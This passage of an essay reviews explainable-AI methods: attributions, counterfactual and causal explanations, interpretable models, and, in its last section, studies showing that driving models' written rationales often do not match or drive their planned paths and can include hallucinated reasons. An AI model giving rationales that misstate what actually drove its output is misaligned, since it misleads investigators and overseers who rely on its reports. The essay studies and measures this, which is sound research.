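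Attributions can help with that last problem. If a heat map highlights a metal marker on a chest X-ray, an engineer can cover the marker and run the network again. If the heat map was wrong, the engineer has lost only a few minutes. Certifying a model based on its heat maps is far riskier, since Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that explanations can miss a shortcut entirely.

Examining attributions across many cases may make shortcuts easier to find. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks regions of medical images by their attributions across a whole dataset. It compares the rankings for the model under test with those for two other models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a sensitive attribute of the patient. A region that matters to the model under test and the attribute predictor, but not to the balanced model, is a candidate shortcut. This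 could reveal patterns that nobody would notice in single images, though engineers would still have to confirm each one.

### The defence of imperfect explanations

Some critics reject post-hoc explanations altogether. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation that fully matched the model would be the model itself, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, accept that these explanations do not replicate a model's reasoning but deny that this makes them useless. Doctors' explanations often do not match how they reached a judgement, and colleagues rely on them anyway. Scientists also learn from idealized models that are literally false.

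Hatherley and colleagues think explanations can give doctors a functional understanding of a system, meaning that they can predict how its output would change with the input. They cite an experiment in which explanations improved this ability, and another in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate. They also think explanations can help doctors justify their own decisions, if the hospital supplies other evidence about the system's reliability and training data. They concede that explanations may not reliably reveal shortcuts.

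This is a good answer to Rudin, but it is less convincing against Bilodeau and colleagues, because they showed that SHAP and integrated gradients are not guaranteed to predict how an output will change. The experiments that Hatherley and colleagues cite show that explanations can help with particular models and tasks. A hospital that wants this benefit from another system could show its doctors some of that system's explanations, ask them to predict what the model will do when an input changes, and then run the model to check their predictions.

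## Counterfactual and causal explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would have altered the model's output. It is easier to check than an attribution score because a reviewer can make the change and run the model again. But this check confirms only how the model behaves, and people often want to know what to do about a patient or a power grid.

### Finding the nearest input with a different output

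Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here *f* is the model, *x* the actual input, x′ the altered input and y′ the output the user asked about. The first term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from y′, and the second grows with the distance between *x* and x′. In practice, the software solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. It can use the same algorithms that train neural networks, but it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed.

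Researchers usually add constraints. The altered values should be plausible, which rules out a heart rate of 400. Only a few inputs should change, so that people can understand the explanation. If the explanation is meant to guide action, it should change only inputs that someone can alter, so a patient's age has to stay the same.

Suppose a hospital alert fires when

0.8 × lactate + 0.05 × heart rate − 6.5

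exceeds 0. Lactate, here in millimoles per litre, builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. A patient with a lactate of 3 and a heart rate of 90 scores 2.4 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.4, so the alert fires. It would not have fired if the lactate had been 2.5, or if the heart rate had been 82, because either change brings the score down to 0. A lactate of 2.75 with a heart rate of 86 would also do it, as would any number of other combinations.

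Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how the software measures distance. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that different inputs rarely have comparable scales, and the model doesn't determine how many beats per minute equal one unit of lactate. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical case lies from the median, and adding up the results. Suppose the model's output would change if either lactate changed by 0.5 units or heart rate by 8 beats per minute. On an ordinary ward where the median absolute deviation is 0.5 for lactate and 10 for heart rate, the lactate change has a distance of 1 and the heart rate change 0.8, so the explanation names heart rate. In an intensive care unit where the deviation is 1 for lactate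 and still 10 for heart rate, the same patient's lactate change has a distance of only 0.5, so the explanation names lactate.

Measuring distance by adding up the changes also favours explanations that alter a single input. With the ward's scales, using straight-line distance would instead give an explanation that lowers both lactate, to about 2.8, and heart rate, to about 85.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one may involve something they cannot change. It can also mislead an auditor. If the nearest counterfactual changes a person's race, the model's output for that person depends on race, but the output may still depend on race when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged, just as the alert depends on lactate even when the explanation mentions only heart rate.

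For images, the nearest counterfactual can be useless to a reader, because searching for it is almost the same as searching for an adversarial perturbation, a set of tiny changes to many pixels that makes a network mislabel a picture. An X-ray altered in this way may look identical to the original. Knowing that such a small change removes the pneumonia label would be useful to an engineer but would teach a radiologist nothing about the patient's lungs.

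### Why a cheap generator was not running

Engineers can also use counterfactuals to explain the results of conventional optimisation software, which can be puzzling even though people wrote every equation. Britain's electricity system operator has come under pressure to explain "skips", in which it passes over a generator that looks cheaper than the one it uses. Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, developed a way to explain such decisions by finding the smallest change in demand that would have brought the generator into use.

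Their main example is a network with five connection points and five generators. The cheapest generator can produce 500 megawatts (MW), but the optimal power flow calculation sets it to 233.8. A user asks why it is not producing at least 400. The software then solves

minimise Σ |dᵢ − dᵢ⁰|, such that p is the cheapest dispatch for demand d, and p₅ ≥ 400

where d⁰ is the actual demand at each point, d the altered demand, p the output of the generators and p₅ that of the cheapest one. The answer is that demand at one point would have had to be 190 MW instead of 140. Raising demand there by 50 MW lets the cheapest generator produce 166 MW more, because it relieves a congested line. That line was not the one with the highest congestion price, so a dispatcher who went by the prices would have looked in the wrong place.

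In a second example, the software schedules generators over a day and starts an expensive one for the morning peak. If demand at 7 a.m. had been about 18 MW lower, the software would have started a cheaper one instead. The cheaper generator could not increase its output fast enough to follow the actual rise in demand.

These searches are slow because one optimisation sits inside another. Every candidate demand has its own cheapest dispatch, and the solver has to work out which of the network's limits that dispatch would reach. On a test network with 300 connection points and 2,058 constraints, neither of two exact methods answered any of 200 questions within the limit of ten minutes per question. Fritz and Bukhsh then identified the limits that the dispatch had always or never reached in 5,000 earlier solutions, and assumed that this would not change. With that shortcut, the software answered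 all 200 questions, taking 6.6 seconds on average and 29 at most.

The shortcut can miss the smallest change. On a network with 57 points, its answers altered demand by an average of 10.2% of the peak, compared with 4.3% for the better exact method. The calculations also use the DC approximation and vary only demand, so they would not reveal that a lower bid from the generator would have had the same effect. Still, the answer a dispatcher gets accounts for how the rest of the grid would respond, because the inner optimisation recalculates every generator and line.

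### Changing an input is not treating a patient

Nobody has a complete set of causal equations for a patient, but counterfactuals can still be generated for a predictive model. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) did this for a neural network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They trained the network on 284,302 hospital admissions, using 55 inputs recorded over time. The explanation software replaced as few of a patient's inputs as possible with those of other patients, until the predicted risk fell below the 95th percentile. In five realistic test cases, this required replacing three to five inputs.

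In one case, the predicted risk would have fallen below the threshold with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and a lower concentration of delivered oxygen. This makes sense as a description of the model, because staff give more oxygen to sicker patients, so a high concentration is a sign of danger. But following it as advice could be fatal, because it would mean turning down the oxygen of somebody who is struggling to breathe. The 39 nurses and doctors in the study also saw feature attributions and rules, and the attributions had the strongest effect on their trust and understanding.

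The simple alert has the same problem. A drug that slows the heart from 90 to 82 beats a minute would silence it, but would not treat an infection that was making the heart race. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) traces this to models learning to use any input that helps predict the outcome, whether or not it causes the outcome. Changing an input may therefore change only the prediction. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes recommending such changes as "fooling the predictor" and proposes limiting recommendations to actions that improve the person's real condition.

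Acting only to change the prediction can also make the model less accurate. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies this in lending, where applicants might open dummy credit card accounts to raise their scores. If many people do so, the scores predict repayment less well, the lender retrains the model, and the old advice stops working. A hospital that treated the inputs to its alert rather than the illness could have the same problem, because a normal heart rate would become a weaker sign that a patient is well.

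Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* that a counterfactual that makes minimal changes to a few past readings is of little use to a clinician, who has to plan treatment over hours or days. They also found current methods unreliable when measurements vary slightly, as they always do on a ward.

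### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. Data sufficient to answer a question at one level are not enough to answer one at a higher level without further assumptions. The table applies the three levels to the alert, following *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018).

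| Level | Example | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do patients with a slow heart rate deteriorate? | Past records |
| Intervention | How often would patients deteriorate if we slowed their hearts? | A randomised trial, or records plus causal assumptions |
| Counterfactual | This patient had a fast heart rate and deteriorated. Would slowing it have prevented that? | A model of how each outcome comes about |

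A made-up ward shows how far apart the first two levels can be. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have a serious infection, and 160 of those have a fast heart rate. So do 160 of the other 800. Infection causes 30% of patients to deteriorate, compared with 5% of the rest, and heart rate itself has no effect. In the records, 17.5% of patients with a fast heart rate deteriorate but only 6.5% of those with a slow one. To find out what would happen if doctors slowed everybody's heart, an analyst has to take the risk in each group and weight it by the group's share of all patients:

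P(deteriorate | do(slow)) = 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

The notation "do(slow)" means that somebody sets the heart rate instead of observing it. Ten per cent of these patients deteriorate whether or not their heart rate is slowed, so the drug would achieve nothing. Heart rate would still be a valid warning sign for a model trained on the records, and an analyst could not learn from more records of the same kind that treating it was pointless. To work this out, the analyst would need to know that infection affects both heart rate and deterioration, and have a record of who was infected.

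A trial would settle the second question but not the third. Suppose half the patients given a drug in a trial survive, and so do half the patients not given it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save every patient who would otherwise have died and kill every patient who would otherwise have lived. Both possibilities fit the trial's results. For a patient who died without the drug, the chance that it would have saved them is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

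The word "counterfactual" has two meanings in this field. In explainable AI, as *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) notes, it refers to any example with a different outcome. At the third level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, it refers to what would have happened to a particular patient had something been different.

### Building a structural causal model

Researchers answer questions at the third level with a structural causal model. They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects, then write an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes and a term for everything else that affects it.

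For the alert, suppose that a shortage of fluid in the body raises both lactate and heart rate:

lactate = 1 + D + u₁

heart rate = 70 + 10D + u₂

where D is the shortage in litres, and u₁ and u₂ cover everything else about the patient. If the patient is short of one litre, a lactate of 3 means that u₁ is 1, and a heart rate of 90 means that u₂ is 10. To ask what would have happened with half a litre more fluid, the analyst keeps those two values, sets D to 0.5 and recalculates. Lactate falls to 2.5, heart rate to 85 and the score to −0.25. For the drug that slows the heart, the analyst replaces the second equation with "heart rate = 82". The score falls to 0, but lactate stays at 3 and the patient is still short of a litre.

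A single action can change several inputs at once, which ordinary counterfactual explanations do not account for. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) give the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if applicants save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the bank balance rises too. Such side effects can also work against the person. Karimi and colleagues proved that acting on a counterfactual explanation is generally guaranteed to work only if the inputs it changes do not affect any others.

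All of this assumes that the graph's arrows are right and that none are missing, since leaving out an arrow means claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor influences two of the variables. Pearl notes that in some graphs these assumptions cannot be tested with the data at all. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that even with the right graph, nobody can guarantee that an action will work unless they know the true equations.

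One response is to calculate a range instead of a single answer. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this for sequences of decisions, such as the doses given to a patient with sepsis. Its software looks for the fewest changes of treatment that would have led to a better outcome under every causal model that fits the data. Without further assumptions, the range often runs from 0 to 100%. The paper narrows it by assuming, for example, that an outcome that did occur cannot become less likely in the imagined case.

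### How an error in the graph spreads

Suppose a hospital's analysts wrongly draw an arrow from heart rate to lactate. The two rise together in the records, so the equation fits well, perhaps with lactate increasing by 0.1 per beat. The analysts would then predict that slowing the heart from 90 to 82 lowers lactate from 3 to 2.2 and the alert score to −0.64. But lactate would stay at 3, and anything they calculated from the predicted value, such as the risk of organ failure, would also be wrong.

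Even unlimited data may fit several causal graphs equally well, with some arrows pointing in opposite directions. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this ambiguity can cause. They simulated 1,000 people who had received an unfavourable decision, then searched for an action that would reverse it. They compared relying on one graph, picked at random from those that fit, with requiring the action to work under most or all of them.

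| The action has to work under | 3 variables: recommended | Actually worked | 20 variables: recommended | Actually worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One graph picked at random | 945 | 557 | 433 | 181 |
| At least 80% of the graphs | 925 | 882 | 436 | 184 |
| Every graph | 906 | 896 | 341 | 251 |

With three variables, checking every graph removed nearly all the failures while only slightly reducing the number of recommendations. With 20 variables, about a quarter of the recommendations still failed. The 80% rule was hardly better than picking a graph at random, because it let an action fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be among those four. All 436 of its recommendations passed a second check against the fitted models, but only 184 worked. The test conditions were also favorable, since the true graph was always among the candidates and there were no hidden common causes.

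Driving data present similar difficulties. In *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested one of the company's driving models on 1,996 real video clips. They disturbed the images in seven ways, including extra brightness, fog, rain and a blocked sensor, and recorded how far the model's planned path moved. They then used software to learn a causal graph from the results.

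The graph connected only brightness, darkness and random noise to the change of path, out of seven disturbances. Comparing the clean clips directly with the disturbed ones showed that all seven had an effect. An engineer who took a missing arrow to mean no effect would have wrongly concluded that rain and blocked sensors were harmless. A less strict statistical threshold added fog but not the other three. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute those missing links to a test that was too weak to detect small effects in sparse data.

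The researchers could make the direct comparison because they had added the disturbances themselves, whereas crash investigators have to work backwards from what the car did. In one clip, extra brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth among the inputs, and the causal model diagnosed a consequence of the fault instead of its cause. Across the benchmark, software that tried to identify the cause from its effects was right 30.4% of the time, slightly less than the 30.8% that always naming the most common cause would have achieved.

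## Models built to be understood

Attributions and counterfactuals both explain a black box that has already been built. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when the stakes are high, developers should train an interpretable model instead of a black box, because an interpretable model's explanation is its own calculation and is therefore faithful.

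Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know whether the case at hand is in the other 10%. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs may get the reasons wrong. For example, suppose a model uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data Rudin studied, so an explanation based on race could match most of the model's predictions even if the model never uses race.

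Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, at least on tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The team gained much more accuracy by reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting them. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful inputs.

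Such models take more work to find. One approach is to search for the set of rules that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The exact search is computationally hard, and experts have to help decide what counts as interpretable in their field.

### Many models for the same data

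*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses the Rashomon effect to explain why a simple model can match a complex one. The effect, named after a film in which four people give different accounts of a murder, is that many datasets allow a large number of different models that are about equally accurate. The table shows four that predict loan defaults. The last three columns show how much each model's error measure rose when the researchers scrambled one input.

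| Model | Accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Balance relative to credit limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The additive model is interpretable and at least as accurate as the others. Rudin and colleagues think this is common when outcomes are noisy, as they are in lending and much of medicine. Noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so many perform about equally well. If every complex model has a simpler one close to it, a large group of equally good models will probably include some simple ones.

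This argument gives a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that one exists. It is also weaker when the data has little noise. For example, whether a photograph shows a pedestrian usually has a clear answer, and far fewer models may get it right. Rudin and colleagues limit their claim mainly to noisy tabular data.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Some versions also include a few pairs of inputs:

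score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, fⱼ is the curve for input *j*, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of inputs. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used version, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A clinician sees one graph per input, with risk on the vertical axis, and a heat map for each pair. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 until 50 and climbs to 0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. With a baseline of −2.2, an 86-year-old with that fever and otherwise neutral readings scores at least −0.85, which converts to at least a 30% risk of death. The graphs are the whole model, so the clinician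 needs no separate method such as SHAP to divide the score among the inputs.

Additive models are harder to read when they have many terms or jagged surfaces. Caruana and colleagues built another additive model, for hospital readmissions, with more than 4,000 terms, and could show only the most important ones for each patient. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in explainable boosting machines are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge, and instead restricts each surface to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, this method was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those that include terms for pairs of features.

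### Why a model learned that asthma protects patients

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network rated a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors they asked said the pattern was probably real, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at such high risk that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment there brought their death rate below average. Caruana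 (2017) adds that asthmatics tend to seek care sooner.

The model had correctly learned who survived under the care that patients received. But it was intended to help decide who should receive that care, and relying on it could have led to asthmatics being sent home. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive treatment. Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as correct for an insurer but unsafe for treatment decisions.

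The neural network had almost certainly learned the pattern too. The researchers knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care. The researchers chose logistic regression for use on patients because they could see its negative weight for asthma and change it.

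Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients. Their additive model found the asthma pattern again, and its graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. An expert can delete or redraw such a curve. On this dataset, the readable model ranked patients at least as well as a random forest, with a score of 0.857 compared with 0.846.

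Engineers could have found the asthma pattern in the neural network by switching the asthma input on and off, but only if they had thought to try it. The additive model showed the effect of every input, including those nobody suspected. Reviewers still needed medical knowledge to see that the asthma curve was dangerous, and they could have missed a harmful pattern that looked medically sensible. Deleting a curve may not fully remove its effect, because the curve for a related condition can carry part of it.

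### Concept bottlenecks

Additive models need inputs that mean something to people, so they don't suit the pixels of an X-ray. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits prediction into two steps. For knee X-rays, a network first estimates ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A second, smaller network then grades the arthritis from those findings alone. If the first network mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that finding and get a new grade.

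The first network remains a black box, and its scores can carry information beyond the named findings. Suppose it rates a bone spur at 0.91 in one knee and 0.94 in another. Both scores mean "yes", but if developers train the two networks together, the second can learn to use the small difference as a signal of something else.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrated this with two artificial concepts and an outcome that was positive if either was present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the number for the first concept also indicated whether the second was present. In their example of how this could harm a cancer patient, a model that recommends treatment from a biopsy might encode signs of metastasis in its number for tumour grade. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change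 the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that leakage can be difficult to detect because it doesn't reduce accuracy.

Developers can prevent leakage by training the two networks separately and passing only a yes or no for each concept from the first to the second. But if the list of concepts is incomplete, the model can't use the information it leaves out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that incomplete lists are normal and that models should have a controlled channel for the missing information. With only 22 concepts for identifying birds, a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. One with 500 extra unnamed signals reached 73.3% and still responded properly when people corrected its concepts.

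Espinosa Zarlenga considers the result a useful partial explanation. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to correct a finding, but a safety reviewer would want to know what the unnamed signals contain, since they could include a shortcut like the metal markers on chest X-rays. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees the concern is legitimate but replies that shortcuts affect neural networks in general.

### Prototype networks

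Bird experts often justify an identification by pointing to parts of a picture and comparing them with known examples. Prototype networks imitate this. During training, the network selects patches of training images as prototypes for each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It compares a new image with all the prototypes and computes

class score = Σ weight × similarity to prototype

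The explanation consists of the matching patches and their weights. Rudin, who helped develop the method, reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

If a prototype showed a metal marker, a radiologist would spot the shortcut at once. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so the radiologist can see that it matched two patches of lung but not whether it matched them by texture, brightness or something else.

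*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) applies a similar idea to tables. Each prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes of training cases. A doctor could therefore look up the past patients behind a risk score, but an opaque network still determines how much each patient counts.

### Physics-informed networks

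Developers can also build knowledge into a network without making it readable. A physics-informed network is trained to reduce its prediction error plus a penalty for breaking a known physical law. In a model of power flow, the penalty could be the power left unaccounted for at each substation.

Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026), in *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, did this for electricity demand in Texas. Their known relationship is a curve fitted to past data, not a law of physics. It puts demand at about 51,000 megawatts at 0°C, 38,000 at 18.5°C and 78,000 at 38°C, because people heat their homes in the cold and cool them in the heat. They trained two networks to minimize

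squared error + 0.1 × curve penalty + 0.05 × ramp penalty

and averaged the two forecasts, giving the more accurate network more weight. The curve penalty applies only when a forecast is outside the normal range for the temperature. The ramp penalty applies when the forecast changes by more than about 4,800 megawatts in an hour.

They trained the networks on data from 2018 to 2022 and tested next-hour forecasts on data from 2024 and 2025. The average error was 1.18% over the whole test period and 2.07% in 142 extreme events, which they identified by unusual demand. They gave no separate figure for normal conditions, though it must be somewhat below 1.18%. In the extreme events, the two penalties reduced the typical error by 14.7%, from 1,861 to 1,587 megawatts. They did not report whether the penalties also helped in normal weather.

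The penalties discourage implausible forecasts during training but do not prevent them in use. The curve could also make forecasts worse if new data centres change how demand depends on temperature. The networks are still as opaque as before, so Abubakkar and colleagues use SHAP to explain them.

### Accuracy by type of data

On tables of measurements, interpretable models still compete well with boosted trees, which were long the standard choice. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared six methods on 40 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model, had the highest average ranking score, 0.9188, compared with 0.9174 for the best boosted trees. That lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the boosted trees appear from the averages to have led by about 0.001, a difference that would rarely matter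 to a hospital.

Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, are stronger competitors. They use the labelled rows of a new table to make predictions for it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one such model, TabPFN, averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for boosted trees. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that by November 2026 two newer models, LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular, led the TabArena benchmark of 51 datasets. Rudin's claim therefore needs more qualification for tabular data than it did in 2018.

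A model that performs better on average may lose that advantage on a particular task. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that an explainable boosting machine scored 0.843 and the foundation model TabICL scored 0.844. The boosting machine processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A hospital could then see whether it faces the choice London describes between accuracy and explanation.

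Results for images are mixed. On knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues' best concept models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than a standard network's 0.441. Radiologists use the same findings to assign the grade, so the list of concepts was nearly complete. On 200 bird species, the standard network was wrong 17.5% of the time and the concept models 19.9% to 24.3%. The most accurate concept model was trained jointly with little weight on the concepts, and Parisini and colleagues found the most leakage under those conditions.

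*Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) used a lung nodule's size and eight named features to predict whether it was malignant. At a new hospital, the paper's two models scored 0.72 and 0.73, while size alone scored 0.73. The models had estimated the features poorly from the scans, so the features added almost nothing to the prediction beyond size. Better models of this kind may need more labelled scans, and *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) notes that radiologists' labels are expensive and hard to collect on a large scale.

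No fully readable model competes with large neural networks at driving from video or at open-ended language tasks. An additive model's plots are not meaningful when its inputs are individual pixels, and nobody can list in advance every concept a model may need to interpret a street or a conversation. Developers can still divide a driving system into separate stages, as Cruise did, but each stage that uses a neural network remains a black box.

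## Reasons in the model's own words, and readings of its internal activity

Some neural networks that drive cars write out their reasons in ordinary English before they choose a path. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace. A passenger or an accident investigator can read it without training, unlike a chart of Shapley values. But the trace is another output of the same black box, and readers can easily mistake it for a record of the calculation.

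### How a driving model produces its reasons

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that handles images, text and movement together. It takes in recent frames from the car's cameras, the car's own recent motion and usually a navigation instruction. From these it writes a rationale, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then a trajectory, a series of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds. With x for the inputs, c for the text and a for the trajectory, the two steps are

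c ~ p(c | x)

a ~ p(a | c, x)

where "~" means that the model draws its output from a probability distribution. The x in the second line matters most here. It means that the pedestrian can affect the trajectory through the sentence, or directly through the images, or both. If the whole effect comes directly through the images, the sentence may be perfectly true and still have nothing to do with why the car stopped.

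The models connect text and movement in different ways. AutoVLA writes its reasons and then picks movements from a fixed list, as if they were more words. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write one sentence, and a separate component then draws the path using the language model's internal state. In OmniDrive, the planner doesn't depend on the text, so the text can't have caused the path.

Developers present the text as a way to explain driving decisions, which they hope will help with approval and public trust. They also hope that writing out the steps will improve the driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) separate these two aims in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. Reasoning is functional if it improves the decision, but it can do that without being faithful.

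Some unfaithfulness may come from the training data. Developers often have a larger model write reasons for recorded drives and show it the path the car actually took, so a driving model trained on those reasons learns to justify a known outcome. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), human raters found severe hallucinations in 50.0% of the reasons written with knowledge of the path and 29.0% of those written without it. In one example, the text cited a mandatory-turn sign that wasn't in the scene.

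### Changing the words

The most direct way to test whether a driving model's written reasons affect its planned path is to change only the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They let each model write its reasons, edited them, fed them back and measured how far the planned path moved. One edit changed the decision from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. Others inserted a decision from a different scene or deleted the text.

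Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average distance in metres between the old and new paths.

| Model and test data | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
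| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | <0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to removing the text than to changing its meaning. For ORION, changing the decision stated in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing the text. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded substantially to every change of meaning. Its largest response was 19% of its response to blank cameras and moved the end of the path by about 2.1 metres on average. But deleting the sentence made no more difference than rewording it, so the model hardly seems to need the true text to plan its path, even though false text can change that path.

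Ignoring a false sentence may be the safer behaviour. If the sentence is "the road is clear" but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop. So a weak response in this test isn't evidence of bad driving, but it does give crash investigators reason not to assume that the sentence determined what the car did.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, ran a harsher version of this test on a single scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reasons with five contradictory ones, including that the light had turned red and that the car should turn left. When the cameras and the car's recent motion were available, these replacements barely changed the path planned by any of the four models. OpenREAD began to follow the text when they hid the images. Alpamayo-1.5 did not follow it even when they hid both the images and the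 motion history.

That result is hard to reconcile with the 0.64 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured for the same model. I expect their larger test to be the better guide, because Chembu and colleagues judged the paths by eye and used one open junction with a green light, where there is little doubt about how to drive. In both tests, the images were the dominant influence.

Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models 7,285 questions about cause and effect on the road, such as whether a parked car was influencing the driver. The models' accuracy on these questions barely correlated with their accuracy in predicting the path (r = −0.1). A developer therefore can't use good answers about a scene as evidence of good driving in it, or the reverse.

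### When the words and the path agree

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the model's unaltered text described the path correctly. They took scenes in which the model had written that it would move left or right and looked at which side the path ended on.

| Model and test data | Scenes | Path matched the text |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 74 | 89% |
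| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 155 | 46% |

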